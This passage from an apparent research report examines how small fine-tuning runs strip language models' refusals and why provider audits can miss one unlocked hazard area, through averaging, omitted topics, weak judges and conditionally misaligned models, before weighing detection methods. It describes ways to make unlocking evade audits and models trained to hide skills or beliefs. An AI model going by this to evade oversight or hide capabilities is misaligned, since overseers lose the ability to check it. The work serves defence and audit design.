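| 10 | 88.8 | 50.0 | – |
| 50 | 87.0 | 80.3 | 93.0 |
| 100 | 91.8 | 80.0 | 99.5 |
| 500 | – | – | 100 |
| 2,000 | – | – | 100 |

Ten examples were nearly as effective as larger datasets for GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose results with more examples differed by less than the margin of error for 330 requests (about five points). The smaller Llama 2 model needed more examples, but its results leveled off by 50. Larger datasets also meant more training in this experiment, so increasing both together made little difference beyond 50 examples.

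Yang and colleagues also trained eight models from five organizations on 100 examples each. Before this training, the models gave harmful answers to between 0% and 25.5% of the requests. Afterward, each did so at least 98% of the time. Meta had used about 100,000 examples in Llama 2's safety training, about a thousand times as many as the researchers used to undo it.

Later models have not required much more data. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites a study that removed GPT-4's safeguards with 340 examples, and *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ten examples quickly weakened refusals in Llama-3.1-8B. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that training on a single prompt weakened a model's refusals in every category of a broad benchmark.

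Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the dataset contains no harmful examples. After Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on a standard set of harmless instructions, its rate of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. The smaller Llama 2 model's rate rose from 0.3% to 16.1%.

Choi, Du and Li (2024), in *Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, kept the total at 3,000 examples and varied the harmful share. A Llama 2 model gave harmful answers 35.2% of the time when 300 of the examples (10%) were harmful, and 40.9% of the time when 900 (30%) were. Tripling the harmful examples therefore added less than six points. When the team trained on only the harmless examples from the 30% mix, the rate was still 32.0%. The test and judge differed from those in the 2023 studies, so these rates aren't comparable with the ones in the table.

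### Why so little is enough

Because safety training leaves a model's knowledge in place, fine-tuning only has to change whether the model answers. Results from Yang and colleagues fit this view. The larger Llama 2 model's rate of harmful answers rose from 0 to 99.5%, while its average score on six tests of general ability fell only from 55.8 to 55.1. In a test with 30 training examples, Orgad and colleagues similarly found evidence that disabling the parameters behind harmful answers had left the underlying knowledge intact. The change also carries over to new requests. In measurements that Huang and colleagues reproduce, a model that was learning harmful training examples also became more likely to produce harmful answers it had never seen.

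By a rough estimate, changing whether a model answers or refuses takes far less information than teaching it a subject. Specifying which of the two it should do takes one bit. Specifying the right value for a fact from 1,000 possibilities takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, so 10,000 such facts would take about 100,000 bits. A few examples can convey a rule like "answer everything", but not a large body of facts that the model never learned.

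In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) deliberately hid models' skills to test how much data it takes to recover them. They trained models to do a task well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Then they fine-tuned the models on good answers to prompts without the password. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, one good answer often restored most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred, perhaps because a model can learn much less from a single letter than from a full solution. The number of examples is therefore an imprecise measure of the amount of data.

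The comparison with refusals is inexact. Greenblatt and colleagues had hidden the skills in their models themselves, so they knew the skills were there. They point out that with ordinary safety training, it is harder to tell whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or teaches it again.

The superficial alignment hypothesis is a broader version of this idea. *LIMA* (2023) proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use. If so, the later training should need only a small dataset, and *LIMA* used 1,000 examples.

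Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, call the hypothesis an oversimplification at best. In their experiments, a handful of examples changed a model's style, but its performance in math and multi-step reasoning kept improving with more data. The improvement followed a power law:

performance = *a* × *n*^*b*

Here *n* is the number of examples, and *a* and *b* are constants for a given model and task. Each tenfold increase in *n* multiplies performance by the same factor, so performance does not level off early. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) also concludes that alignment is not entirely superficial. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) attributes part of the dispute to vague terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities".

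Refusals can be easy to remove even if the hypothesis is wrong about math, as long as the model already knows enough to answer the requests it refuses.

### Keeping the effect within one area

Researchers who trained models on one area used hundreds of examples because that was how many they had available. Mushtaq and colleagues took between 620 and 700 prompts for each model and target area from existing test sets, and they did not vary the number. Their work shows that this many can be enough for a fairly narrow effect, but not whether fewer would be enough. Dataset size also can't explain why some of their results were narrow and others broad, since the cybersecurity and physical safety datasets were about the same size.

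A literature search found no study that varied the amount of data from a single area and also measured refusals in other areas, though one may exist. The closest studies do not meet both conditions. Qi and colleagues varied the amount of general harmful data but reported results by category only for the 100-example version. Yang and colleagues tested three categories left out of the training data, but that data could cover up to ten others. Choi and colleagues reported only overall scores.

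Yang and colleagues fine-tuned models on 100 examples drawn from two, four, eight or ten categories and tested each model on held-out requests. The average harmfulness score rose only from 0.0138 with two categories to 0.0153 with ten, an increase of about 11%. This suggests that examples from two categories made the model nearly as harmful elsewhere as examples from ten, although scores on this scale are hard to translate into refusals.

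Greenblatt and colleagues also found that training on one kind of problem could restore hidden skills on other kinds, and even skills that the team had locked with a different password.

To keep the effect narrow, training has to teach the model both to answer within the area and where the area ends. The amount of data needed probably depends on how clearly the model already separates the subject from its neighbors. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* offers some indirect support, showing that a model's activations on particular questions before narrow training could be used to predict how well aligned its answers to those questions would be afterward.

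*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports a related result from an artificial setting where the researchers controlled everything the models learned. They trained bad behavior into one combination of subject and task, then looked for it across 96 combinations, keeping the length of fine-tuning constant. When the task was easy, the amount of bad behavior in the pretraining data had little effect on how far the behavior spread. When the task was hard, more bad behavior in pretraining raised the spread from about 0.20 to 0.37 of the effect on the trained combination.

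The effects of the same fine-tuning can therefore spread further in one model than in another. If this also holds for refusals, the minimum amount of data needed for a narrow effect may differ by model and area.

### Adding a skill the model lacks

If a model did not learn the relevant knowledge in pretraining, fine-tuning has to supply it, and the amount of data needed depends on how much is missing.

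*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) measured how much text on a subject a model needed to catch up with one that had learned the subject normally. When the researchers suppressed knowledge that a model had learned in pretraining, the model caught up within 13 million tokens. A model pretrained on data that excluded the subject needed 92 million, about seven times as many.

Both figures are far larger than the amounts that remove refusals. Yang and colleagues' examples averaged about 180 words, so 100 of them contain about 18,000 words, or roughly 24,000 tokens. Restoring the suppressed knowledge took more than 500 times as much text, and teaching the missing knowledge took nearly 4,000 times as much. Yang and colleagues repeated their examples many times during training, and counting those repeats makes the difference smaller but doesn't eliminate it. The goals also differed, since a model that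 has stopped refusing only has to answer, while these models had to predict text on the subject as well as one trained on it normally.

The amount of data needed also depends on how developers kept the subject out of the model. *DETER* (2026) tested a method that suppresses a subject throughout pretraining, in this case medicine. The resulting models needed substantially more medical text to catch up than models trained on filtered data or models whose medical knowledge was suppressed after pretraining. The method's drawback was that it also weakened medical ability beyond the documents the team applied it to. These models were small, but the much larger models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data were also slow to relearn their missing subject.

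An estimate of how much fine-tuning data would make a model dangerous in some area means little unless we know what the model learned in pretraining.

### What a dataset's size and subject reveal

A company that reviews fine-tuning jobs can't infer from a small dataset that the effect will be narrow. After fine-tuning on ten examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the most harmful kind of answer to 88.8% of the 330 requests from Qi and colleagues. The other 37 could include all 30 requests from at most one of the 11 categories, so at least ten categories were affected.

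The subject of the training data does not reliably predict which refusals will weaken, either. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) describes training Llama-3-8B on harmless reasoning and medical tasks. Harmful answers increased in all 11 categories of a standard benchmark, most of all in malware, fraud and political campaigning. Qi and colleagues had found that the same three categories, along with economic harm, were among the most vulnerable when they trained older models on harmless data.

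If malware refusals fell after a job like this, a provider might suspect that the customer had uploaded malware, even though the data contained only medical questions. Predictions from the data about which refusals will weaken can also be wrong. In the experiment by Tian and colleagues, general harmful material weakened refusals of malicious-code requests more than code data did. Providers can't tell from a dataset's size or subject which refusals it will weaken, so they also need to test the finished model in areas the data doesn't cover.

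## Why a broad refusal audit can miss one unlocked area

A refusal audit tests a finished model with harmful requests from several categories, so auditors don't have to guess from the training data which refusals have weakened. A model can still pass after losing nearly all its refusals in one area. The simplest reason is that the average refusal rate across all categories can stay high when refusals drop in only one.

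### How an average shrinks a large fall

Suppose an audit has *N* prompts, of which *n*ᵢ belong to area *i*, and the model refuses a share *r*ᵢ of those. Its overall refusal rate is

*R* = Σ (*n*ᵢ / *N*) × *r*ᵢ

Each area counts in proportion to its share of the prompts. If further training changes refusals in the target area alone, the terms for all the other areas are the same before and after, and they cancel when we subtract one total from the other. That leaves

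fall in *R* = (target area's share of the prompts) × (fall within the target area)

If a parent model refuses 95% of requests in every area and a modified version refuses only 5% in the target area, the refusal rate in that area has fallen by 90 points. How much the overall rate falls depends on the test.

Two published benchmarks give realistic sizes for a broad audit. HEx-PHI, which Qi and colleagues built for the fine-tuning experiments described earlier, has 30 prompts in each of 11 categories. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) has 10 prompts in each of 44 categories. The last column of the table covers a topic that has no category of its own and appears in two of 330 prompts. Rates are in percent, and falls and margins are in percentage points.

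| | One category of 11 | One category of 44 | Two prompts in 330 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts on the target area | 30 of 330 | 10 of 440 | 2 of 330 |
| Overall refusal rate, parent model | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Overall refusal rate, modified model | 86.8 | 93.0 | 94.5 |
| Fall | 8.2 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Margin of error | 4.3 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

The margin of error assumes that the auditor tests the two models on separate random samples of prompts. For the first column, it is

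1.96 × √((0.95 × 0.05 + 0.868 × 0.132) / 330) ≈ 0.043

Only the first fall is larger than its margin. In the other two cases, an auditor who saw just the overall rates could not tell the unlocked model from its parent. The formula slightly overstates the error for a test with a fixed number of prompts per category, but correcting for that doesn't change any of the three results.

The problem is usually worse for real models, because few of them refuse 95% of all prompts. Xie and colleagues tested 56 models and found that GPT-4o answered 30% of the requests and Llama-3-70B answered 35%. Random variation is larger at these rates. If a parent model refuses 65% of 440 prompts, the margin is about six points, which is three times the drop in the refusal rate from unlocking one category.

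An unlocked area is also easier to miss when a test has few prompts about it. When Xie and colleagues sorted the prompts from ten earlier datasets into their own categories, fraud was more than three times as common as self-harm. If a test were 9% fraud and 3% self-harm, a 90-point drop in the refusal rate on fraud would lower the overall rate by 8.1 points, while the same drop on self-harm would lower it by only 2.7.

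### Comparing replies to the same prompts

An auditor can do much better by giving both models the same prompts and looking at which replies changed. Much of the random variation between two separate audits comes from one happening to draw harder prompts, which can't happen when both use the same prompts.

In the 44-category test, the parent would refuse nine or ten of the ten target prompts and the modified model would refuse none or one, so about nine replies would change from refusal to compliance. Suppose nothing else changed. If the changes were random, each would be equally likely to go in either direction, and the probability that all nine went toward compliance would be

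(1/2)⁹ = 1/512 ≈ 0.2%

With a paired comparison, the fall in refusals that we could not detect with separate samples is hard to explain as chance. In the 11-category test, about 27 replies would change from refusal to compliance. If changes in either direction were equally likely, the probability that all 27 would go that way is less than one in 100 million. But when only two prompts concern the target area, the probability is (1/2)², or one in four, so even a paired comparison can't rule out chance.

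This advantage is smaller when a model's replies vary from one run to the next. Suppose 12 of the other 430 replies also changed, six in each direction. The auditor would then see 15 changes toward compliance and six toward refusal, and chance alone would produce a split at least that lopsided toward compliance about 4% of the time. Sorting the changed replies by category would help a lot, because nine of the 21 would come from one group of ten prompts.

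The two tests must also match in wording and setup. Xie and colleagues found that one kind of rewording led all eight models they tried it on to answer more of the requests, by 8 to 19 percentage points. Small differences in prompt formatting raised some models' rates by 7 to 30 points. Either effect is far larger than the two-point fall from unlocking one category of 44.

A paired comparison also requires the parent model. A company that offers fine-tuning always has it, but someone who downloads a modified open-weight model may not know which model it came from.

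### Topics that the audit leaves out

Averaging across areas hides information that the audit has already collected. An auditor who suspects a problem can still calculate a separate refusal rate for each area from the saved replies. This won't work for the target area if the audit contained no prompts on it.

This can happen by chance. Suppose an auditor draws 330 prompts at random from a large pool, and weapons chemistry makes up 0.5% of the pool. Each draw has a 99.5% chance of being about something else, so the probability that all 330 miss the topic is

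0.995³³⁰ ≈ 0.19

About one such audit in five would contain no prompt on weapons chemistry, and about half would contain at most one. To bring the probability of missing the topic below 1%, the auditor would need 919 prompts, and a typical sample of that size would still include only four or five on weapons chemistry.

Most benchmarks are fixed lists of prompts, though, so the probability that one includes a given topic is either zero or one. If a list has no prompts on a topic, the audit will miss removed refusals on that topic in every model, and repeating it will give the same false reassurance.

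Amazon researchers trained small models to comply with cybersecurity requests. An audit of their Qwen models without any cybersecurity prompts would have found only a small drop in refusals. Based on the rates that Mushtaq and colleagues report, the parent version refused an average of 67.8% of prompts across the other six areas, compared with 64.0% after unlearning in cybersecurity and 63.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. Both retrained versions had lost most of their cybersecurity refusals.

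Adding cybersecurity as a seventh area with equal weight makes the change much easier to see. For the unlearned version, the seven-area average falls from 71.4% to 56.2%, and cybersecurity accounts for about 12 of those 15 points. Most benchmarks give a single hazard much less than one-seventh of the weight.

### Which hazards the lists name

HEx-PHI has a malware category but none for chemical or biological hazards. Qi and colleagues took its categories from the uses prohibited by OpenAI's and Meta's policies, which grouped weapons with subjects such as self-harm under the risk of physical harm. A model unlocked only for weapons chemistry would therefore show up, if at all, in the physical harm category. Averaging would dilute the change within that category, just as it does across a whole test. If two of the category's 30 prompts were about weapons chemistry, its refusal rate would fall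 from 95% to 89%.

SORRY-Bench has a category for system intrusion. Xie and colleagues chose narrow categories partly because broad ones such as "illegal activities" combine very different requests, and partly so that users could concentrate on the risks they care about. The drawback is that each category has only ten prompts, so each reply changes the refusal rate by ten points. That is enough to detect a fall from 95% to 5%, but not to measure a modest one.

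Arditi and colleagues used two other sets of test prompts in their study of the refusal direction. One of them, JailbreakBench, averages ten prompts in each of its ten categories, which include malware and hacking but not chemical or biological weapons. The other set has one category for chemical and biological weapons and drugs, and another for cybercrime. Two audits of the same model could therefore give different results on its safety because they used different prompt sets.

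MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, grades hazards separately in its AILuminate benchmark. MLCommons' results page for one model, *GPT-4o mini (API)*, includes a grade for "indiscriminate weapons", which covers chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The page also gives an overall rating based on the replies to all prompts. This rating has the same averaging problem, which a buyer can avoid by reading the separate grades.

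### The checks that fine-tuning providers run

OpenAI and Microsoft can block a fine-tuned model, so their checks have more practical effect than any public benchmark. Both set a separate threshold for each category, so good behavior in one category can't make up for bad behavior in another.

None of OpenAI's 13 categories explicitly covers chemical, biological or cyber hazards. The closest is "illicit", which covers instructions for illegal acts, and OpenAI's example is a question about how to shoplift. The other 12 include two each for hate, self-harm, sexual content and sensitive data, and one each for threatening harassment, violence, propaganda and advice that breaks OpenAI's policies.

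A threshold for such a broad category can still miss a narrow change. Suppose OpenAI blocked any model that failed on more than 10% of "illicit" prompts, that the parent failed on 5%, and that one "illicit" prompt in 20 was about weapons chemistry. If a customer's training lowered refusals on that subject by 90 points, the failure rate would rise by

0.05 × 90 = 4.5 points

The model would fail on 9.5% of the prompts and still pass the audit. These figures are invented, because OpenAI's guide gives neither the thresholds nor the number of prompts. With a stricter threshold or a larger share of chemistry prompts, the audit would detect the change.

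Microsoft's system simulates conversations with the fine-tuned model and blocks deployment if too many replies contain violence, sexual content, hate or material about self-harm. Working malware contains none of these, so a model that wrote it on request could pass all four checks. The simulated conversations might not turn to malware, and even if one did, the system would have no obvious category for recording the problem.

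The table compares the tests by the categories closest to chemical, biological and cyber hazards.

| Test | Closest categories | What happens with each category |
|---|---|---|
| HEx-PHI | Malware; physical harm, including weapons | Testers can calculate a separate rate |
| SORRY-Bench | System intrusion | Testers can calculate a separate rate |
| JailbreakBench | Malware and hacking; physical harm | Testers can calculate a separate rate |
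| AILuminate | Indiscriminate weapons | MLCommons publishes a grade |
| OpenAI's fine-tuning check | Illicit; advice | OpenAI blocks models that miss the threshold |
| Microsoft's fine-tuning check | None | Microsoft blocks models that miss the threshold |

None of the three hazards is named in the two checks that can stop a model, and a poor result on a benchmark for one of those hazards is not enough to stop it. Neither company says it compares the fine-tuned model with its parent. A fixed threshold alone cannot distinguish a model that has always failed 8% of a category's prompts from one whose failures have just risen from 1% to 8%.

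The providers may have reasons for these choices. Most customers fine-tune models for routine purposes, and the most likely accident is a model that becomes offensive or says something dangerous to a person in distress. The listed categories suit that risk well but are much less suited to detecting a deliberate attempt to unlock one hazard area.

Providers also have safeguards outside the model. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, another guide for developers, describes a system that sorts requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk. If an organization keeps sending high-risk requests, OpenAI warns it and then cuts off its access, usually after seven days. The company says it may also block individual users for suspicious biological or chemical activity. These safeguards cover two of the hazards missing from the fine-tuning check and don't depend on whether the model refuses.

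But the two systems seem to cover different models. OpenAI's fine-tuning guide lists only the GPT-4.1 family for its standard service. These models came before GPT-5, so the monitoring system in the safety guide would not apply to them, though OpenAI may monitor them in other ways.

Customers have less to rely on when they use open-weight models. Microsoft's *Safety evaluations transparency note* says the company has not evaluated the open models that customers get through its platform from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and tells customers to run their own evaluations.

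### When a judge mistakes an answer for a refusal

An audit with the right prompts and a separate rate for each area can still fail if it scores the replies badly. The easiest method is to search each reply for stock phrases, as Park and colleagues did.

Searching replies for stock refusal phrases produces two kinds of error. The search counts a reply as a refusal when the model opens with an apology or a warning about ethics but then gives full instructions. Xie and colleagues count such a reply as compliance, because the user gets the help. The search also counts unhelpful replies as compliance if they contain no stock phrase. It would have counted the refusals that Mushtaq and colleagues' Qwen model wrote as computer code this way.

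The first kind of error is the more dangerous one in this setting, because it hides an unlocked area. Let *a* be the share of real refusals that the judge labels correctly, and *f* the share of harmful answers that it wrongly labels as refusals. For a model whose true refusal rate is *r*, the judge reports

reported rate = *a* × *r* + *f* × (1 − *r*)

If *a* and *f* are the same for both models, subtracting one reported rate from the other gives

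reported fall = (*a* − *f*) × true fall

Suppose the judge correctly labels 90% of refusals but also labels 40% of harmful answers as refusals because they include a warning. The measured fall in the refusal rate is then only half the true fall. In the 11-category test, it shrinks from 8.2 points to 4.1, while the margin of error for separate samples grows from 4.3 points to 5.4. The audit could have detected the fall with an accurate judge, but the measured fall is now smaller than the margin of error.

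Xie and colleagues measured how well different judges agree with people. Six of them labeled 7,040 replies by hand, and they used most of these labels to test the automatic judges. They report Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of replies on which the judge and the person agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Searching for stock phrases scored 37.3%, GPT-4o scored 78.9%, and a 7-billion-parameter model that the team trained for the purpose scored 81.0%.

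People labeled 30.4% of the replies as compliance. If a judge labeled the same share as compliance, the two would agree by chance on about 58% of replies (0.304² + 0.696²). A judge with a kappa of 37.3% would then disagree with people on about 27% of replies, and a judge with a kappa of 81.0% would disagree on about 8%.

A language model used as a judge can still score poorly. A small Llama model prompted to reason step by step scored below zero, largely because it refused to judge replies to harmful requests. Llama Guard 2, a model built to screen for unsafe content, scored 39.0%, hardly better than the phrase search. Such models may be good at recognizing unsafe text in general but poor at deciding whether a particular reply gives the user the help they asked for.

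### Clean results in one setting

An audit can cover the right subject, score the replies correctly and still miss a problem that appears only in certain settings. The best evidence comes from *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, April 2026), which tested whether common remedies for emergent misalignment remove it or only make it harder to find.

They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on material that usually causes the problem and tried several remedies. They then asked the models eight open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly, and collected 100 answers to each. Then they repeated the questions in a form that resembled the harmful part of the training.

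In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, mixed with ordinary recipes without fish. One version of the model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions and did as well as the original model on a test of truthfulness. When the researchers changed a question about being bored on a road trip to one about being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. When they added a reference to the maritime industry to the question about making money, 4.3% were misaligned.

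The gap was wider in models trained on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary chat. On the standard questions, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1 in every mixture. When the researchers asked for answers in a code-like format, the rates rose with the share of insecure code, reaching 25.0% for GPT-4o and 43.3% for GPT-4.1. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers in that format, so the format alone was not the cause.

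Further training on good examples helped more. After 10,000 of them, a GPT-4o model previously trained on insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. In the code format, it gave them only 0.41% of the time, but that was still about ten times the rate on the standard questions. Another remedy left GPT-4.1 giving misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when questions resembled its training, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o.

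Dubiński and colleagues also found averages misleading in their results. In the mixtures of code and chat, the overall rate rose steadily with the share of insecure code, but the rate for some questions peaked at an intermediate share and then fell.

The study used harmless questions and found bad behavior in the answers. It did not measure refusals, so it shows only by analogy how an audit of harmful requests could fail. The analogy is reasonable because a model that learns to behave badly only in settings like its training could plausibly learn to stop refusing in the same way. If it did, an audit with a few plainly worded malware requests might get only refusals, even though the model would answer the same requests in the setting it was trained on. Egler and colleagues similarly warn that, in a deliberate attack, a model may seem entirely harmless under evaluation and reveal dangerous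 behavior only under conditions that the attacker knows.

*REPIT* (Siu, Henry and colleagues, 2025) reports that modified models answered questions in one hazard area, weapons of mass destruction, while still scoring as safe on standard benchmarks.

### When spillover gives the change away

People who think that refusals share one mechanism have a good reply to the arithmetic above, which assumes that nothing changes outside the target area. In most experiments something does. With spillover, the formula becomes

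fall in *R* = *w* × *d* + (1 − *w*) × *s*

Here *w* is the target area's share of the prompts, *d* is the fall within it and *s* is the average fall elsewhere. In the 44-category test, a 90-point fall in the target area contributes 2.0 points to the overall fall. If refusals in the other 43 categories fall by an average of four points, they contribute another 3.9. The total of 6.0 points is well above the margin of error. Because the other areas make up nearly all of the test, slight spillover into them can affect the result more than the complete loss of refusals in the target area.

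Spillover can also allow an audit that leaves out the target area to reveal a problem. When Mushtaq and colleagues targeted physical safety, refusals in other areas fell so far that almost any audit of those areas would have revealed a problem.

The reply fails when the target is narrow enough, as with Qwen and cybersecurity. It can also fail when the person doing the training takes steps to protect the other refusals. Mushtaq and colleagues tried this to make targeted changes safer. In one of their versions of Mistral, refusals in physical safety fell from 94% to 28%, but average refusals in the other six areas rose from 60.0% to 68.6%, mostly because the model now refused nearly all cybersecurity requests. These gains offset most of the loss, so the equally weighted average across all seven areas fell by only about two points.

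That was the most extreme of four attempts. In the other three, average refusals outside the target area still fell by 9 to 20 points, so preserving them is not easy, at least in models of this size.

Even when spillover lowers the overall refusal rate enough to notice, the auditor may mistake the change for accidental weakening. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on harmless instructions, its rate of harmful answers rose by 26 points, a much larger change than the six-point fall in refusals in the 44-category example. Blocking every model with a six-point fall would turn away many ordinary customers, but a provider that tolerated falls as large as those from harmless training would let the unlocked model through.

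## Ways to find or prevent a single unlocked area

Most of the ways an audit can miss an unlocked area come from how auditors choose and count prompts and average the results, and better audit design can fix much of this. Other methods involve checking the model's internals or the customer's training data for signs of the change. A provider can also alter the fine-tuning process so that the model keeps its refusals.

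### Testing each area against the parent

The easiest measure is a better refusal audit. The auditor sets a threshold for each hazard category, as OpenAI and Microsoft already do, but applies it to the drop in refusal rate from the parent model and adds the hazards that those companies' lists leave out. A provider selling an authorized cybersecurity variant could waive the cybersecurity threshold and keep the rest.

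The number of prompts depends on the size of the fall that the auditor wants to catch. Suppose the parent refuses 95% of requests in a category and the modified model refuses 70%. If each model gets its own random sample of prompts, the number needed per model is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.70 × 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.70)² ≈ 33

The 1.96 limits false alarms, and the 0.84 gives the auditor an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. A correction for small samples raises the required number of prompts to about 44. With only 16 prompts, the fall would be about as large as its margin of error, so the auditor would miss it about half the time.

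An auditor needs fewer prompts if both models are given the same ones. About a quarter of the replies would change from refusal to compliance. If none changed the other way, six changes would be convincing, because all six would go in that direction by chance only 1.6% of the time. With 31 prompts, the auditor has an 82% chance of seeing at least six. HEx-PHI's 30 prompts per category are therefore about right for a fall in refusals of this size. SORRY-Bench's ten are far too few, since they give only about a 2% chance of seeing six changes.

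Checking 44 categories gives 44 chances of a false alarm. To keep the overall risk about the same as for one category, the auditor would have to see 11 changes in a category instead of six. That takes about 53 prompts per category, or 2,332 in all. Running that many prompts through two models takes little effort, but writing them and checking the scores takes more, especially in subjects where only a specialist can tell a dangerous answer from a useless one.

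Severe hazards warrant more prompts, because a small drop in the refusal rate matters more there. Detecting a drop from 95% to 85% takes about 138 prompts per model, according to the first formula. An auditor might reasonably use that many for weapons chemistry and only 30 for political campaigning.

Reporting the worst category beside the mean would have revealed the problem in the version of Mistral that lost 66 points in physical safety while its seven-area average fell by only two. But when many categories are tested with few prompts each, the lowest score is often low by chance. If a model's true refusal rate is 95% in all 44 categories, and each category has ten prompts, there is about a 40% chance that at least one category will show a refusal rate of 70% or lower. The worst score is therefore hard to interpret without the number of prompts used, and an auditor should retest that category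 with new prompts before blocking anything.

Even a well-designed audit misses hazards for which nobody wrote prompts, and models that comply only in settings like their training.

### Listing what a model refuses

Topic discovery addresses the first of those gaps by getting the list of topics from the model. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) built a crawler that writes the start of the model's reply so that the model continues with a list of sensitive subjects. The crawler removes duplicates, has the model write six requests about each subject, and then submits them to the model. A subject counts as refused if the model declines to write or to fulfill at least half of the requests. Refused subjects become starting points for further rounds, and another model groups them into topics at the end.

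The team tested the crawler on Tulu-3-8B. The model's developers had published its safety training data, so the 36 topics it had learned to refuse were known. The crawler found 83% of them within 1,000 prompts. Asking the model what it refuses revealed 77%, with fewer prompts. Both methods found all 16 topics that involved harm. The topics they missed were harmless, such as sharing a dream or asking for recommendations.

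The crawler did better on DeepSeek-R1-70B, where it found politically censored topics that direct questions had not revealed. It also found refusals on political topics in a compressed version of a model that Perplexity had retrained to remove them, although Perplexity's own fixed benchmark had detected none in the retrained model.

An auditor could run the crawler before and after fine-tuning and look for topics that disappear from its list of refused topics. This is a proposal; Rager and colleagues compared the lists of several related models but did not use them to look for an unlocked area. The method would probably work best when fine-tuning removes nearly all refusals on a topic. If the model refused only 5% of requests on a topic, the topic would almost never pass the crawler's test of six requests. If the model still refused 70%, the topic would pass 93% of the time and stay on the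 list.

Chance omissions are another problem. If each crawl independently found 83% of refused topics, the chance of finding a given topic the first time and missing it the second would be

0.83 × 0.17 ≈ 0.14

Of 36 topics, about five would seem to disappear even if the model had not changed. The crawler should miss a smaller share of harmful topics, since it found all 16, but a sample that small is still compatible with a true detection rate of about 83%.

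Crawling only the parent model and using its list of topics to write the audit would be safer. The auditor would then put requests on every listed topic to both models, so the audit would cover topics that a second crawl might miss. This would help with hazards that a standard benchmark omits, but it would take about a thousand extra prompts for each parent model. It could still fail if the crawler merged weapons chemistry into a broad topic such as "weapons", because the auditor might then write few requests about chemistry.

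### Comparing the two models internally

Fine-tuning can also leave evidence in a model's activations, even when the model is processing text unrelated to its training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran models and their parents on 10,000 samples of ordinary text. At each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference:

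*δ* = average of (*h*(modified) − *h*(parent))

Here *h* is the list of activations in a middle layer. The researchers translated *δ* into the words it most resembled and also added it to the modified model's activations while the model wrote. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the translation produced words such as "culinary", and adding *δ* made the model's answers to unrelated questions drift toward recipes.

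They gave these results to an AI agent, which could also ask both models five questions. The agent identified the broad subject of the training for 30 of 33 models, or 91%. An agent without the internal results did so for only 39%, even with 50 questions.

None of the 33 models had been trained to stop refusing. Most had learned false facts, and the others had learned bad advice, a word game or a preference for cats. All of them had narrow training, so there is no false-alarm rate to go with the 91%. The signal mostly disappeared when training included unrelated text, and Minder and colleagues warn that narrowly trained research models may be unrealistically easy to read.

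In a follow-up, *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compared only the scores that the two models give to each possible next token. They counted which tokens fine-tuning boosted most often across ordinary text, and this beat the earlier method at every level of training-data mixing they tested. They also tried it on a 70-billion-parameter model that other researchers had given 52 false beliefs and then trained to hide them. The boosted tokens pointed to at least a third of the beliefs. Different reference texts revealed different beliefs, so a single pass does not find them all. This paper, too, gives no false-alarm rate for ordinary customers' models.

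A model trained to answer harmless chemistry questions and one trained to help with chemical weapons might both show signs of training on chemistry. An auditor who found these signs would know to test that subject, but would still have to give the model harmful chemistry requests to find out whether the area was unlocked.

Two later methods try to measure harmful training directly. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) filtered out activation differences that seemed to reflect writing style and scored what remained. In a model with only half a billion parameters, with the threshold set to keep false alarms below 2.5%, the score perfectly separated versions trained on data containing 1% harmful medical advice from versions trained on clean data. Training on harmless legal material gave no signal, so the score was not just detecting a change of subject.

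The method did worse in a test on larger models. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, tried it on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The probability that a harmfully trained model scored higher than a harmless one was between 0.66 and 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. They had to adapt the method to their setup, which may explain some of the drop.

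Their own method, TRACE, doesn't run the model at all. It subtracts the parent's parameters from the modified model's and compares the result with the changes in a set of reference models. Some of the references learned to comply with harmful requests, and the others learned to refuse them or to do ordinary tasks. TRACE fits the unknown change as a mixture:

change ≈ *a* × (harmful reference) + *b* × (harmless reference)

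score = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

For example, if *a* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.9, the score is 0.25. When 5% of the training data taught harmful compliance, TRACE had a 0.995 probability of ranking a harmful model above a harmless one. It also separated models that had seen the same harmful prompts but learned opposite responses, so it was detecting compliance rather than exposure to harmful subjects, which the subject-finding methods can't do. In practice, the false-alarm rate would depend on the provider's threshold.

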